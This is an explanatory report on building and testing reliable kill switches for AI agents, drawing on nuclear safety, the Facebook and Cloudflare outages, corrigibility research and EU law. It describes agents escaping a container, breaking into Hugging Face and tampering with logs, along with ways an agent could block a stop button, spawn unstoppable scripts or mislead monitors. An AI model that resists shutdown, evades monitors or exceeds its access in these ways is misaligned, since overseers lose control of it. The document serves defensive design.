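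Tamper resistance was still an open problem a year later. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that licensed chips will need robust protection against attackers with the resources of a state. This protection matters a great deal if the chip's owner wants to keep an agent running, but less against an agent that has only remote access to the chip.

The other weakness is coverage. CNAS would apply the controls mainly to specialised data-centre chips, so they would not reach a model small enough to run on a home computer. Nor would they reach older chips without a security module. A licence also applies to the whole chip, so withdrawing it would interrupt every customer who uses that chip. Chip licences are therefore a poor first response to one misbehaving agent, but they could be a useful backup against a large model that has spread beyond its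 developer's control.

### Collateral damage in shared data centres

The same problem is worse for a whole building. Some British MPs have proposed letting the government order data-centre shutdowns in an AI emergency. In response, A-Team Insight, a financial technology publisher, warns in *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* that such an order could also stop trading, settlement and risk systems that share the infrastructure. It accepts that a shutdown could work against a system concentrated in one place.

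Suppose a dangerous agent uses 50 of the 20,000 machines in a data centre. Cutting the building's power would stop 400 times as many machines as necessary. If one of the other machines runs an ambulance dispatch system, the shutdown could do more harm than the agent.

Stopping only the 50 machines is better but requires staff to know which ones they are. A-Team Insight argues that without maps of what depends on what, operators may have to choose between leaving a dangerous system running and disabling unrelated services. A company can best avoid that choice before the agents start, by giving high-risk agents their own machines, accounts and network segment so that even a crude stop affects little else. Dedicated machines cost more because they sometimes stand idle, but the expense is reasonable for agents that could attack other systems.

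### Failover that restarts the agent

Cloud engineers design services to survive the loss of a data centre. A typical system checks every ten seconds that each site is working and, after three failed checks, sends the traffic elsewhere. If operators shut down one site to stop an agent, failover could have it running at another site about 30 seconds later. Queued tasks may start there too.

A stop order therefore has to reach the software that handles failover. One solution is a central record of stopped agents that every site must read before it starts a job. Operators should also freeze the queues, because a task that an agent has already scheduled may still run after the agent is stopped.

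If a site cannot read the record, it must either start the job or refuse it. Refusing is safer for an experimental agent. For an agent that supports an emergency service, starting may be less risky, because an ordinary outage is a more likely cause of the failure than an attack.

A central record can cause a widespread outage. In June 2025, a faulty policy record at Google reached every region within seconds, and a mistaken stop order could spread just as quickly. Engineers can reduce this risk by requiring each order to name a specific agent or model and by asking for confirmation before an order affects more than a set number of jobs. These precautions add little delay to an order that affects only a few jobs.

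Failover makes it harder to stop an agent by shutting down a building, but the copies usually depend on the same scheduler, identity service or model provider, and operators can cut them off there. Stopping the agent is much harder when the copies share nothing that the operators control.

### Weights that are already public

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run them on their own machines, with their own keys and without the developer's monitoring. The developer's kill switch stops only the copies on the developer's servers. OpenAI had never released the model behind the July break-in, so it could lock that model away.

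Recalling published weights is impractical. Suppose 1,000 people have downloaded a model, and the developer has a 99% chance of persuading each of them to delete it. The chance that all 1,000 copies are deleted is about 1 in 23,000. People may also have passed on copies that the developer knows nothing about. Stolen weights present the same problem, except that the thief has even less reason to cooperate.

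Other people can still cut some of the paths. A cloud provider can close the account that runs the model, a bank can block its payments, and the owner of a targeted system can revoke the credentials the model uses. Licensed chips could eventually stop copies in data centres. Each defender protects only the systems they control, and none of these measures removes the weights, so someone can start the model again elsewhere.

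Public weights let outside researchers study a model and let users run it without depending on one company. For a model that can do little harm, these benefits may easily outweigh the loss of a central stop. The loss is much more serious if the model can break into other companies' systems, so a developer should test for dangerous capabilities before publishing the weights, while it can still withhold them if the results are bad.

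## Keep the stop independent and prove that it works

A developer can revoke a key or lock away a model's weights only if the command gets through. If the command travels over a network that the agents have overloaded, or needs a login from a service they have taken over, it may fail when staff need it. The designer therefore has to keep the stop independent of the system it acts on and test it often enough to find the faults that remain.

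### Independence in nuclear plants and in the cloud

A stop is independent if it does not rely on the power, network, login service or software of the system it may have to shut down, and if nothing in that system can change, block or delay it.

Nuclear engineers start with physical measures. They run the cables of redundant channels through different rooms so that one fire cannot burn them all, connect equipment through devices that pass a signal but no dangerous current, and give each division its own power supply. Preckshot considers these measures well understood but warns that errors in software logic can still spread between computers. This can happen when one computer sends data that another cannot handle, or fails to send data that another is waiting for.

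One-way communication prevents ordinary equipment from sending anything that could interfere with a safety computer. For example, the safety computer can send its readings over an optical fibre to a display that has no transmitter for sending anything back. The NRC's 2007 draft *Highly Integrated Control Rooms* exempted systems from most of its communication criteria if all links between safety and ordinary equipment were one-way and the safety divisions did not communicate with each other.

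The final version, the NRC's *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms—Communications Issues (HICRc)* (2009), accepts two-way links under strict conditions. Outside signals must not be able to inhibit or delay the safety function. The protection against such signals must be inside the safety division, because the equipment sending them may have failed. One processor handles messages and another performs the safety function, and they exchange data only through a shared memory. The safety processor has priority access to that memory and must finish its work on time even if it cannot read the memory. It uses only messages in a fixed format, and no message can make it run different instructions.

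To prevent changes to the safety software during operation, staff must unplug the maintenance computer or use a key switch to break its connection. The NRC does not accept a disconnection that relies on software. It later added this guidance to its *Criteria for Programmable Digital Devices in Safety-Related Systems of Nuclear Power Plants* (2023).

Each measure has an approximate counterpart for a company that runs agents in the cloud.

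| Nuclear measure | What it prevents | Cloud counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Physical separation | One fire or flood destroys both systems | The stop service runs on its own machines, at a site and in a cloud account that the agents' platform does not use |
| Electrical isolation | A fault spreads along a shared wire | The stop service has its own network connection, passwords and keys |
| Separate power supplies | One outage disables both systems | The stop service has its own login service and address lookup, as well as its own electricity |
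| One-way communication | Outside messages block or delay the safety function | The agents' platform can read stop orders but cannot write, delete or hold them back |
| A key switch or unplugged cable | Someone alters the safety software during operation | Changing the stop service requires a physical security key that never connects to the platform |

The cloud versions are weaker because software enforces most of them. Two accounts with one provider may depend on the same login system, and two programs in separate containers may share an operating system. According to Preckshot, if two programs on one computer rely on the operating system to keep them apart, it is hard to defend a claim that they are independent. OpenAI experienced this in July 2026, when agents used a known flaw in the Linux operating system to escape a container and take control of the machine running it.

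Giving the stop service a separate account and login is cheap and probably sufficient for an agent that answers customers' questions. For agents that can attack infrastructure, the stop service should have its own hardware, and the final command should act from outside the agent's machine, for example by closing the machine's port on a network switch.

One-way communication is hard to copy exactly because a monitor has to read what the agents write, and that text has no fixed format. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their message logs. The designer can limit the damage by letting the monitor send the stop service only a few predetermined messages, such as "pause run 512". A monitor misled by an agent might then fail to request a stop, but it could not cancel one ordered by a person.

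### Facebook's outage in October 2021

Facebook's network failed on October 4, 2021, and its engineers needed that same network to repair it. During routine maintenance, someone had issued a command to assess the capacity of the backbone, the private network that connects Facebook's data centres. The command disconnected every data centre. According to Facebook (2021), an audit tool should have stopped the command, but a bug prevented it from doing so.

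A second failure followed in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as facebook.com into the numerical addresses of servers. Facebook had programmed its DNS servers to stop advertising their addresses to the internet if they could not reach a data centre, since this usually meant their own connection was faulty. That was sensible for a fault at one site, but when the whole backbone failed, all the DNS servers withdrew their addresses at once, and nobody could find them even though they were still working.

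The engineers could not reach the data centres through the normal network. Their out-of-band access, a separate connection meant for such emergencies, was down too, and Facebook does not explain why. Many of their diagnostic and repair tools also depended on DNS. The company had to send people to the data centres, where security precautions delayed them further by making the buildings hard to enter and the equipment hard to modify, even with physical access. Richard (2022), in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, puts the outage at about six hours.

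The engineers were trying to restore a system rather than stop one, but a stop command would have needed the same connections. If the data centres had been running agents that were deleting files from local databases, the agents could have carried on while everyone with the authority to stop them was locked out. Expiring credentials would have helped only if the service renewing them was in a different data centre, because one in the same data centre would have kept them valid.

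A reviewer can look for this weakness by listing everything a person needs to use the stop, then everything each of those things needs. An engineer at home may need a laptop, a virtual private network, DNS, a login service, a code sent to a phone and the web page with the stop button. If any of these runs on the platform that the button stops, the engineer needs another way to reach the stop. One solution is a mobile-data connection to a small computer in each data centre that stores the necessary addresses and user accounts.

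Facebook argues that better everyday security is worth a slower recovery from a rare outage. This is reasonable for access that lets someone change the routers, because an intruder could do great damage with it. The argument is weaker for a control that can only stop things, because a thief could use it to cause an outage but not to read data or install software. A company can therefore give a stop-only key to more people and put fewer barriers in front of it.

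### Cloudflare's kill switch in December 2025

Cloudflare, which carries and filters web traffic for other companies' sites, caused an outage on December 5, 2025 by using a kill switch. The outage lasted about 25 minutes, from 08:47 to 09:12 UTC, and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves, according to Cloudflare (2025).

Staff were protecting customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. They began increasing the amount of each request that the company's firewall could inspect, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. An internal tool for testing new firewall rules could not handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so staff turned it off with a kill switch designed to disable misbehaving rules.

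Each firewall rule has an action, such as "block" or "log". The test rules ran through a rule with the action "execute", which tells the software to evaluate another set of rules. Cloudflare had used the kill switch successfully several times, but never on an "execute" rule. The software correctly skipped the rule, but a bug that had been in the code for many years made it try to process the results that the rule would have produced. There were none, so the program failed and returned an error page to the customer's visitors.

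This was Preckshot's first type of logical fault, in which software receives something it cannot handle. It affected customers because the kill switch ran inside the same program that handled their requests. If Cloudflare had run the test rules in a separate program on copies of the requests, staff could have stopped that program without affecting live traffic. This would have made the stop independent, though it would have required more computing power.

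A test could have prevented the outage, but better discipline would not have, because the staff followed the standard procedure. The bug produced an error whenever the affected software processed a disabled "execute" rule, so one trial on one machine with the right configuration would probably have revealed it. Successfully disabling other types of rule did not show that disabling an "execute" rule would work.

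Cloudflare also applied the kill switch too widely at once, through a system that reaches all its servers within seconds. If staff had applied it to 1% of the servers for 30 seconds, the errors would have affected roughly 0.28% of traffic. By May 2026, Cloudflare had changed most of its internal configuration updates to spread gradually, with automatic checks and reversal.

A real emergency leaves less time for a gradual stop. The platform could allow an immediate stop for any type of agent on which the command recently passed a test, and require stopping a small group first for other types. Operators should still be able to skip that trial if the agents are doing serious harm.

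Cloudflare also changed its software to use the last configuration that worked when it cannot read a new one. This would be dangerous in a stop control, because an old list of stopped agents would not include the agent that staff had just tried to stop, and that agent would keep running.

Reversing the December change took about a minute, but staff did not start until 09:11, 21 minutes after automated alerts led them to declare an incident. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) says that security systems kept staff from the tools they needed in both this outage and a longer one on November 18. Some internal systems were also unavailable because they depended on one another. In November, customers who were not already logged in could not reach Cloudflare's control panel because the login page used a Cloudflare product that had failed.

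Only a handful of people could use the company's emergency access, and it gave them few tools. The company has since created backup authorisation for 18 key services, and more than 200 employees practised the new procedures in a drill on April 7, 2026.

Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) favours adding kill switches despite the outage, because every system eventually behaves in ways its operators did not expect, and they then need ways to change it while it runs. Cloudflare's switch had limited several earlier incidents, which supports this view. However, each switch is more software that can fail, and an untested one may cause the next incident.

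### Test from the button to the final effect

A proof test of a kill switch should start with the person who has to use it and end with the physical or practical result. In a test of an agent platform, the on-call engineer receives the alert, finds the control, logs in and gives the order. The software then blocks new launches, shuts down the running agents and revokes their credentials. Something outside the platform must confirm that the agents have stopped sending requests, because a dashboard that displays "stopped" may show only that the software accepted the order.

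Engineers often test a long chain in sections because a complete test would interrupt the plant (the NRC's guide to periodic testing is Regulatory Guide 1.118). Preckshot defines a channel so that engineers can test it from input to output. The channel ends before the valve or pump it controls, which therefore needs its own test. The sections also have to overlap, because if one test ends at a relay's input and the next begins at its output, neither will reveal a broken relay. The valve-by-valve tests of the isolation condenser at Fukushima Daiichi had a similar gap.

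The effect of the test interval follows from the earlier single-channel formula, λT/2. Suppose hidden faults disable a software stop once every ten years on average, so λ is 0.1 a year, and a partial test that sends the command without checking its effect finds 70% of these faults.

| Test programme | Calculation | Probability that the stop fails when needed |
|---|---|---|
| Full test every year | 0.1 × 1 ÷ 2 | 0.050, or 1 in 20 |
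| Full test every month | 0.1 × 1/12 ÷ 2 | 0.0042, or 1 in 240 |
| Partial test every month, with no full test for five years | (0.07 × 1/12 ÷ 2) + (0.03 × 5 ÷ 2) | 0.078, or 1 in 13 |
| Partial test every month and full test every year | (0.07 × 1/12 ÷ 2) + (0.03 × 1 ÷ 2) | 0.018, or 1 in 56 |

Testing monthly instead of yearly makes a failure 12 times less likely. But over five years, monthly partial tests give worse protection than yearly full tests, because the faults that partial tests cannot find accumulate. A record of monthly passes could therefore make staff more confident in a stop that is becoming less reliable.

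Tests can also introduce faults, for example if a technician leaves the stop disconnected. If this happens once in 1,000 tests and nobody notices until the next test, it adds 0.001 to each probability for a full test. The monthly figure rises from 0.0042 to 0.0052. Testing every day would reduce the 0.0042 to 0.00014, but the total would still be about 0.0011, or 1 in 880. Beyond that point, a quick check that staff have reconnected the stop helps more than testing more often.

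### Test again after every release

The formula assumes that faults appear at a constant rate, as they roughly do in many electrical parts. Software does not wear out, but a stop that worked yesterday may fail completely today because someone has changed a permission, renamed a service or released new code.

Cloudflare ran the deployment process for one of its systems more than 50 times in one week. At that pace, there would be about 214 deployments between monthly tests. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking the stop, the stop would have a 19% chance of being broken by the end of the month. Averaged over the month, it would fail about one time in ten, compared with one in 240 in the table.

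The platform should therefore test the stop as part of every release. It can install the new version on a few machines, start a harmless agent on them, trigger the stop, and block the release if the agent keeps running. This takes a few minutes and needs no staff unless the test fails. The platform should also run the test after changes to the network, login service or scheduler, because these changes can break the stop even when its own code has not changed.

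OpenAI draws a similar lesson from its July incident. It reports that several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks can create gaps, so establishing a security guarantee once is not enough. The company is adding automated probes that regularly test its controls.

The stop needs scheduled tests as well as tests at each release. Certificates expire, employees leave with the only security key, and outside suppliers change their services without telling anyone. A monthly test can find these problems.

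Neither schedule would have found Cloudflare's bug if the test had always used a "block" rule, because the code had not changed and the test would have passed every time. The tests should therefore cover every type of target that the switch is meant to stop, and staff should add a test whenever engineers create a new type. A switch that has never stopped a particular type of agent should carry a label saying so.

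### A drill for an agent platform

Automated tests check the software, but a drill also tests whether people can find the control, agree to use it and notice what it failed to stop. A good method is to plant harmless test agents and ask the on-call team to stop them. One person who takes no part in the response starts the agents and keeps the list secret. Each agent sends a signal every second to a recorder outside the platform.

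The planted agents should include difficult cases.

| Test agent | Problem that it can reveal |
|---|---|
| An ordinary agent on the main cluster | The alert, login or stop command does not work |
| An agent that has started three others | The command ends only the first agent |
| An agent that the scheduler restarts after a failure | The command does not block new launches |
| A script that runs once a night | Staff end their search before it runs again |
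| A little-used checkpoint on a forgotten server | The register of models is incomplete |
| An agent at a second cloud provider | One order does not reach every platform |

The clock should start when the first alert goes out and stop at the last signal from the last agent. An average would hide the slowest stop, which is the most important result. If 39 of 40 agents stop within 20 seconds and one continues for three hours, the time to a full stop is three hours.

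When the team declares that everything has stopped, the organiser compares its findings with the secret list and leaves the recorder on for at least another week. OpenAI's response in July 2026 would have passed a drill that ended with the first report of a full stop, even though staff found the checkpoint six days later.

The planted agents can also help estimate how many real ones staff have missed. Suppose the team has to list every agent using a certain model, and finds 180 real agents and 36 of the 40 planted ones, or 90%. If it also found 90% of the real agents, there are about 200 of them and about 20 are missing from the list. The estimate is too low if the real agents are harder to find than the planted ones, which is likely if the organiser put the planted ones in obvious places.

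At least one drill a year should take away something the team normally relies on, such as the login service, DNS or the office chat system. Facebook had long run "storm" drills in which it took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. These drills helped it recover from its October 2021 outage. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and restoring it suddenly could have damaged electrical systems or overloaded the software. The engineers had practised raising the load gradually, and they brought the services back without another widespread failure. But no drill had simulated the loss of the entire backbone network, so nobody had discovered that the emergency access would fail with it.

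The record of a drill should include the time to a full stop, anything that kept running, and every point at which someone had to improvise. If the team succeeded only because one engineer remembered an undocumented command, the drill should be recorded as a failure, since that engineer may be absent next time. Each failure needs an owner and a date for a repeat test. Managers should not punish teams for poor results, or organisers will start to plant agents that are easier to stop.

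A few successful drills are only weak evidence that the stop is reliable. After 12 successes in a row, a reviewer can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 22% of the time. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time, the company would need 299 successes in a row. At 50 releases a week, automated tests could reach that number in six weeks, but they don't test the people involved. The calculation also assumes that the releases do not change the system's reliability.

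All these figures also depend on the agent cooperating. The test agents do not hide, copy themselves or interfere with the stop service, so a drill measures the fastest response the company can expect. OpenAI plans to use other AI agents to attack its controls continuously, which should reveal weaknesses that harmless agents cannot. A successful result would still cover only the methods those attackers tried, and an agent with reasons to avoid a stop might try others.

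## Account for a system that may have reasons to avoid being stopped

An AI agent, unlike an isolation valve, may have a reason to avoid being stopped. It chooses its actions to complete a task, and it usually cannot complete the task once someone has stopped it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell on this point: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Avoiding the stop can therefore become a step towards finishing the work, like finding a file or installing a program, even if the agent has no survival instinct.

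Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argue in *Corrigibility* that agents that maximise expected utility tend to have reasons to avoid being shut down or changed. Expected utility is the average score of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Under almost any scoring rule, such an agent can expect a higher score if it keeps running. It also has a reason to keep its scoring rule unchanged, even if it understands that its programmers meant to give it a different one, because the change would score badly under the current rule.

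An agent is called corrigible if it tolerates or helps people's attempts to correct it or turn it off. It also reports or repairs a broken shutdown button, makes sure that any agents it creates will shut down too, and does not deceive its programmers.

Arbital's *Utility indifference* warns that making an agent stoppable takes more than simple code that ends a program when someone presses a button. A capable agent might disable the code, block access to the button, persuade the operators not to press it, or start another agent that has no button.

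It is less clear that present AI systems maximise anything. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, assumes that they do for the sake of argument, but acknowledges that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to maximising. The argument identifies a risk in agents that pursue goals consistently and does not predict how a particular model will behave. Since 2025, tests have found that some models interfere with shutdown in artificial settings. A designer therefore can't assume that an agent will cooperate, although the tests don't show how often it would resist in ordinary use.

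### Rewarding the agent for shutting down

Soares and colleagues prove that rewarding the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button can fail in two ways, depending on the size of the reward.

Suppose an agent expects to score 100 if it finishes its task, and there is a 50% chance someone will press the button first. The agent can leave the button alone, give up 5 points to block it, or give up 5 points to make sure someone presses it.

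| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Block the button | Make someone press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | **95** | 15 |
| 100 | **100** | 95 | 95 |
| 200 | 150 | 95 | **195** |

With a reward of 20 for shutting down, the agent does best by blocking the button. With a reward of 200, it does best by causing its own shutdown. If it cannot reach the button itself, it might deliberately do harm so that its operators press the button.

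In this example, the agent leaves the button alone only if the reward is between 90 and 110. If interfering loses the agent 1 point instead of 5, the range narrows to between 98 and 102, so a smaller penalty requires a more exact reward. The right reward also changes during the task. If a lucky discovery raises the expected score from 100 to 150, a reward of 100 is no longer enough, and the agent again does best by blocking the button.

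*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes a similar problem in a toy simulation where one program can switch off another that supervises it. The program does this when the reward for serving the supervisor falls below a certain fraction of the program's own reward, about 0.82 in the training setting. To prevent this, the reward for serving the supervisor would have to rise with the program's own reward.

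A technique called utility indifference adjusts the shutdown reward automatically. If U_N scores the agent's normal work and U_S scores a proper shutdown, the agent's score after someone presses the button becomes:

U_S + E[U_N if nobody presses] − E[U_S if somebody presses]

E[ ] means the expected value. The middle term adds the score the agent expected from the work it would have done, and the last term subtracts the score it expected from the shutdown. The agent then expects the same score whether or not someone presses the button, so it will not give up any of its normal score just to change the chance of a press.

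The technique creates other problems. Suppose the agent writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. The formula compensates the agent for any loss from a bad shutdown, so the agent has no reason to make even a small effort to ensure that the machines obey the shutdown command. A software agent could likewise start a script that nobody can stop.

The agent may also have a reason to press its own button after bad news. In one of the paper's examples, the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, for an average of 5. It could build a device that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the formula would give the agent an expected score of 10 whether or not the button is pressed, even though the coin still lands tails half the time.

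Soares and colleagues left the problem unsolved. They also pointed out that "shut down" is hard to define for an agent partway through a construction project, since abandoning the machinery could endanger people nearby. The designer therefore has to choose the safe state before rewarding the agent for reaching it.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a machine that tries to do what a person wants but is uncertain what that is, so it can learn something from her decision to switch it off.

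The machine is considering an action worth U to the person. It doesn't know U, only the probability of each possible value. It has three choices:

- Act without asking, which has an expected value of E[U].
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Defer to the person, which has an expected value of E[max(U, 0)] if she knows U and decides correctly. She allows the action if U is positive and switches the machine off if U is negative.

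Deferring is never worse than the other choices, because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0. It is strictly better if the machine assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person prevents the bad outcome. If she decides wrongly at rate e, she blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones, and the value of deferring falls to 6(1 − e) − 8e = 6 − 14e.

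A more confident machine has less to gain from asking.

| Chance that U is +10 | Act without asking | Defer | When deferring stops being best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14e | Above about 43% errors, when switching itself off is better |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11e | Above about 18% errors, when acting is better |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | Above about 2% errors, when acting is better |

If the person chose at random, e would be 50%, and deferring in the second row would be worth 3.5, half the value of acting. Her decision would give the machine no information, and the machine would have as much reason to protect itself from her as from a lightning strike.

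This example simplifies by using a flat error rate, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Suppose she wrongly blocks 12% of the good actions but wrongly allows only 2% of the bad ones. With a 90% chance that the action is good, deferring is worth about 7.9, which is still better than acting. Their assumption may overestimate people's judgment in emergencies. OpenAI's staff decided on June 27, 2026 that stopping an evaluation was unnecessary, two weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

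Sometimes a machine should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the child should not have a large red off switch. In such cases, someone else should control the switch, such as a remote operator.

An overconfident machine is hard to correct. A designer could strengthen its motive to defer by making it less certain, but a machine that is too uncertain does little useful work. In simulations, the loss of value was greater when the machine had more actions to choose from. A later paper, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), extends the model to any set of beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

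### When an uncertain machine still does not defer

Neth shows that even a little human error can remove the motive. In his example, an assistant can book a hotel immediately or ask its user first. By the assistant's estimate, the booking's value to the user is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking a user who never errs is worth 40.5. If the user errs more than about 1.2% of the time, asking is the worse choice. Errors here include misheard answers, lies and self-deception, so 1.2% is not an unusually high rate.

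Learning what the person wants also differs from obeying her. If her answers were wrong 2% of the time, the assistant would book the hotel even if she said no, because it would treat her "no" as a probable mistake. It would still have no reason to refuse to listen. Some decision rules do give a machine a reason not to ask, for instance because they give extra weight to the worst outcomes, including the chance that the answer is misleading.

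These results weaken the game's main attraction. Designers cannot write down exactly what people want, and an uncertain machine was supposed to make that unnecessary. But if people sometimes err, whether the machine defers depends on the probabilities it starts with, which Neth argues are presumably just as hard to specify. The game shows why uncertainty helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the machine will defer.

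*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) found that a machine may avoid asking even a perfectly rational person if each knows something the other does not. In the paper's main example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code for the job is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

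| Operating system | Run legacy code | Run modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5, because the computer crashes |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code.

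Always deferring is optimal again if the assistant can tell the user everything it has observed. But giving her only some of the missing information can make it optimal for the assistant to defer less. In another version of the example, the assistant's best policy is to always ask if the user sees only the first digit of her version number, but to ask about only one of the two types of code if she sees the whole number.

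The assistant avoids asking only when that benefits the user, but the benefit depends on the scores in the table, and Garber and colleagues point out that such scores may not include everything people care about. They also do not know how often situations like their examples arise in practice. The model includes no penalty for asking, whereas a real approval might take ten minutes. A company that wants a person to approve every deletion should therefore enforce the approval at the gateway that carries out deletions instead of relying on the agent to ask.

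### Learning from interruptions

An agent could also learn from experience to avoid being stopped. In reinforcement learning, an interruption that reduces the agent's reward can teach it to avoid whatever led to the interruption, including the person who can press the stop button. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) looks for learning methods that don't teach an agent to prevent or seek interruptions.

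They prove that one common method, Q-learning, already has this property and that another, Sarsa, is easy to modify so that it does. The methods differ in how they value the next step. Suppose a delivery robot can take a long route worth 7 or a short route that passes a control desk. The short route is worth 10 if the robot continues past the desk and 0 if staff make it wait there, which they do half the time. Unmodified Sarsa uses what the robot actually does next, so it values the short route at 5 and the robot learns to avoid the desk. Q-learning uses the best action available at the desk, even if staff prevented the robot from taking it, so it still values the short route at 10 and the robot keeps taking that route.

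GreaterWrong's *Interruptibility* describes the general idea as updating the agent after an interruption as if it had received exactly the reward it expected, so the agent learns nothing from the interruption. This works for temporary interruptions during learning, and the results depend on limits to how often they occur. It does not remove the motive that Soares and colleagues describe, because an agent that can plan may work out that being stopped would prevent it from finishing its task. A language model may also have learned about off switches from its training data without ever encountering one.

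If a company training a language-model agent scores interrupted runs as failures, it penalises the agent for allowing the stop. Discarding those runs may still teach the agent to interfere. Suppose an agent leaves the stop control alone in 100 runs and blocks it in another 100, and staff try to stop half of each group. If every run that continues succeeds, 50 successful runs remain from the first group and 100 from the second. A model trained to imitate the successes would see interference in two-thirds of its examples. The company should remove every run in which the agent interfered with the control, however good the result.

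### Agents with no preference about how long they run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between outcomes of the same length. Such an agent would prefer completing ten tasks in an hour to completing nine, but would have no preference between running for one hour and running for ten.

Suppose blocking the off switch takes the agent as long as completing one task. If it blocks the switch, it completes nine tasks instead of ten in a one-hour run, and 99 instead of 100 in a ten-hour run. The agent leaves the switch alone because blocking it makes the result worse for each run length, and the agent gains nothing from making the longer run more likely.

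A lack of preference is more robust than indifference. An agent indifferent between two options will choose whichever one gets a small bonus, but an agent that lacks a preference between short and long runs can still lack one after either is slightly improved. To train this behaviour, Thornley and his colleagues have an agent repeat a task and reduce its reward if it keeps choosing the same run length. The agent earns the most reward by varying the length and doing the task well each time. They first tested the method in small simulated grids.

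The proposal assumes that training can produce this pattern of preferences and that it will persist in unfamiliar situations with much more at stake. It also assumes that the agent gives something up by resisting shutdown. If disabling a monitor freed enough computing power for one extra task an hour, the agent would have a reason to disable it unrelated to running longer. Designers would still have to ensure that the agent could not perform its tasks better by tampering with the stop control.

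### Training models to stop safely

OpenAI is training its models to stop safely. This is worthwhile even if the models never resist, because a cooperative agent can report unfinished operations and save its record before the program ends.

It is harder to show that the training will work in a real emergency. Even 1,000 successful tests in a row would be consistent with a failure rate of about 0.3%, or three failures a month at a company that stops 1,000 agents a month. Real emergencies may also differ from the tests, for example because the agent is close to finishing a difficult task or another agent has told it to continue. The tests should include such conflicts.

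Penalising resistance during training may also teach a system to hide it. Soares and colleagues warn that if an agent still has a motive to deceive, a penalty for deception gives it a reason to look for methods the penalty does not cover. A company should therefore keep some of its detectors out of training, so that it can check whether interference has stopped or only become harder to see.

### Duties that remain whatever the agent's motives

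The theory gives designers reasons to prefer some agents to others, but no proposal so far justifies leaving the stop to the agent. The stop still has to be independent of it. The agent should also be unable to edit less obvious settings, such as the shutdown deadline, the list of people who receive alerts and the instructions for restarting a failed job, because changing any of these may let it avoid a stop without touching the button.

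A planned shutdown warns the agent before stopping it. Kubernetes allows 30 seconds by default between the warning and a forced stop, so an agent that makes one tool call a second could make 30 more calls. This delay is useful if the agent cooperates but dangerous if it doesn't, so operators who suspect resistance should cut the agent's network connection and its ability to write files before telling it anything. A separate program can then complete or reverse unfinished operations, using the instructions that the designers recorded for each tool.

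A stop order should also cover every script and sub-agent that carries the agent's label, and the platform should refuse to run any program without a label. These rules matter even with a well-meaning agent, which might start an uncontrolled script because that is quicker.

Staff also need protection from being persuaded by the agent. An agent may have a good explanation for an alert, and staff should read it, but before clearing the alert they also need at least one piece of evidence that the agent could not have written, such as the cloud provider's access records. An agent should be able to request a pause for itself, because it may notice a problem first, but it should not be able to stop other agents or earn a reward for being stopped.

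An attempt to alter the stop control should trigger a stop. An agent doing ordinary work has no reason to touch that control, so even one attempt is strong evidence of a problem, and false alarms should be rare. Staff should preserve the record and check other runs of the same model, even if the attempt failed or seems accidental. Engineers who want an agent to help maintain the stop service can let it propose changes on a separate copy for a person to review and install.

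## Settle who may order a shutdown and what the law requires

On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the owner of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut it down because operators had been sleeping on duty. The shutdown equipment worked, but the NRC no longer trusted the people responsible for using it. The order took effect at once, and neither of the plant's two reactors restarted until 1989, after the NRC approved.

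American AI companies have no such regulator. They also have no legal duty to be able to shut down their own systems, according to Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman whose argument for a new law appears in Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026). For now, a shutdown depends on whoever the company has authorised to order one.

### Duties in Europe, California and Montana

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and controlling critical infrastructure. The safe-state requirement is useful because the provider must decide what condition the system should be in after it stops. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary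 competence, training and authority.

This duty was to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed it a few days before that date. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date is for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

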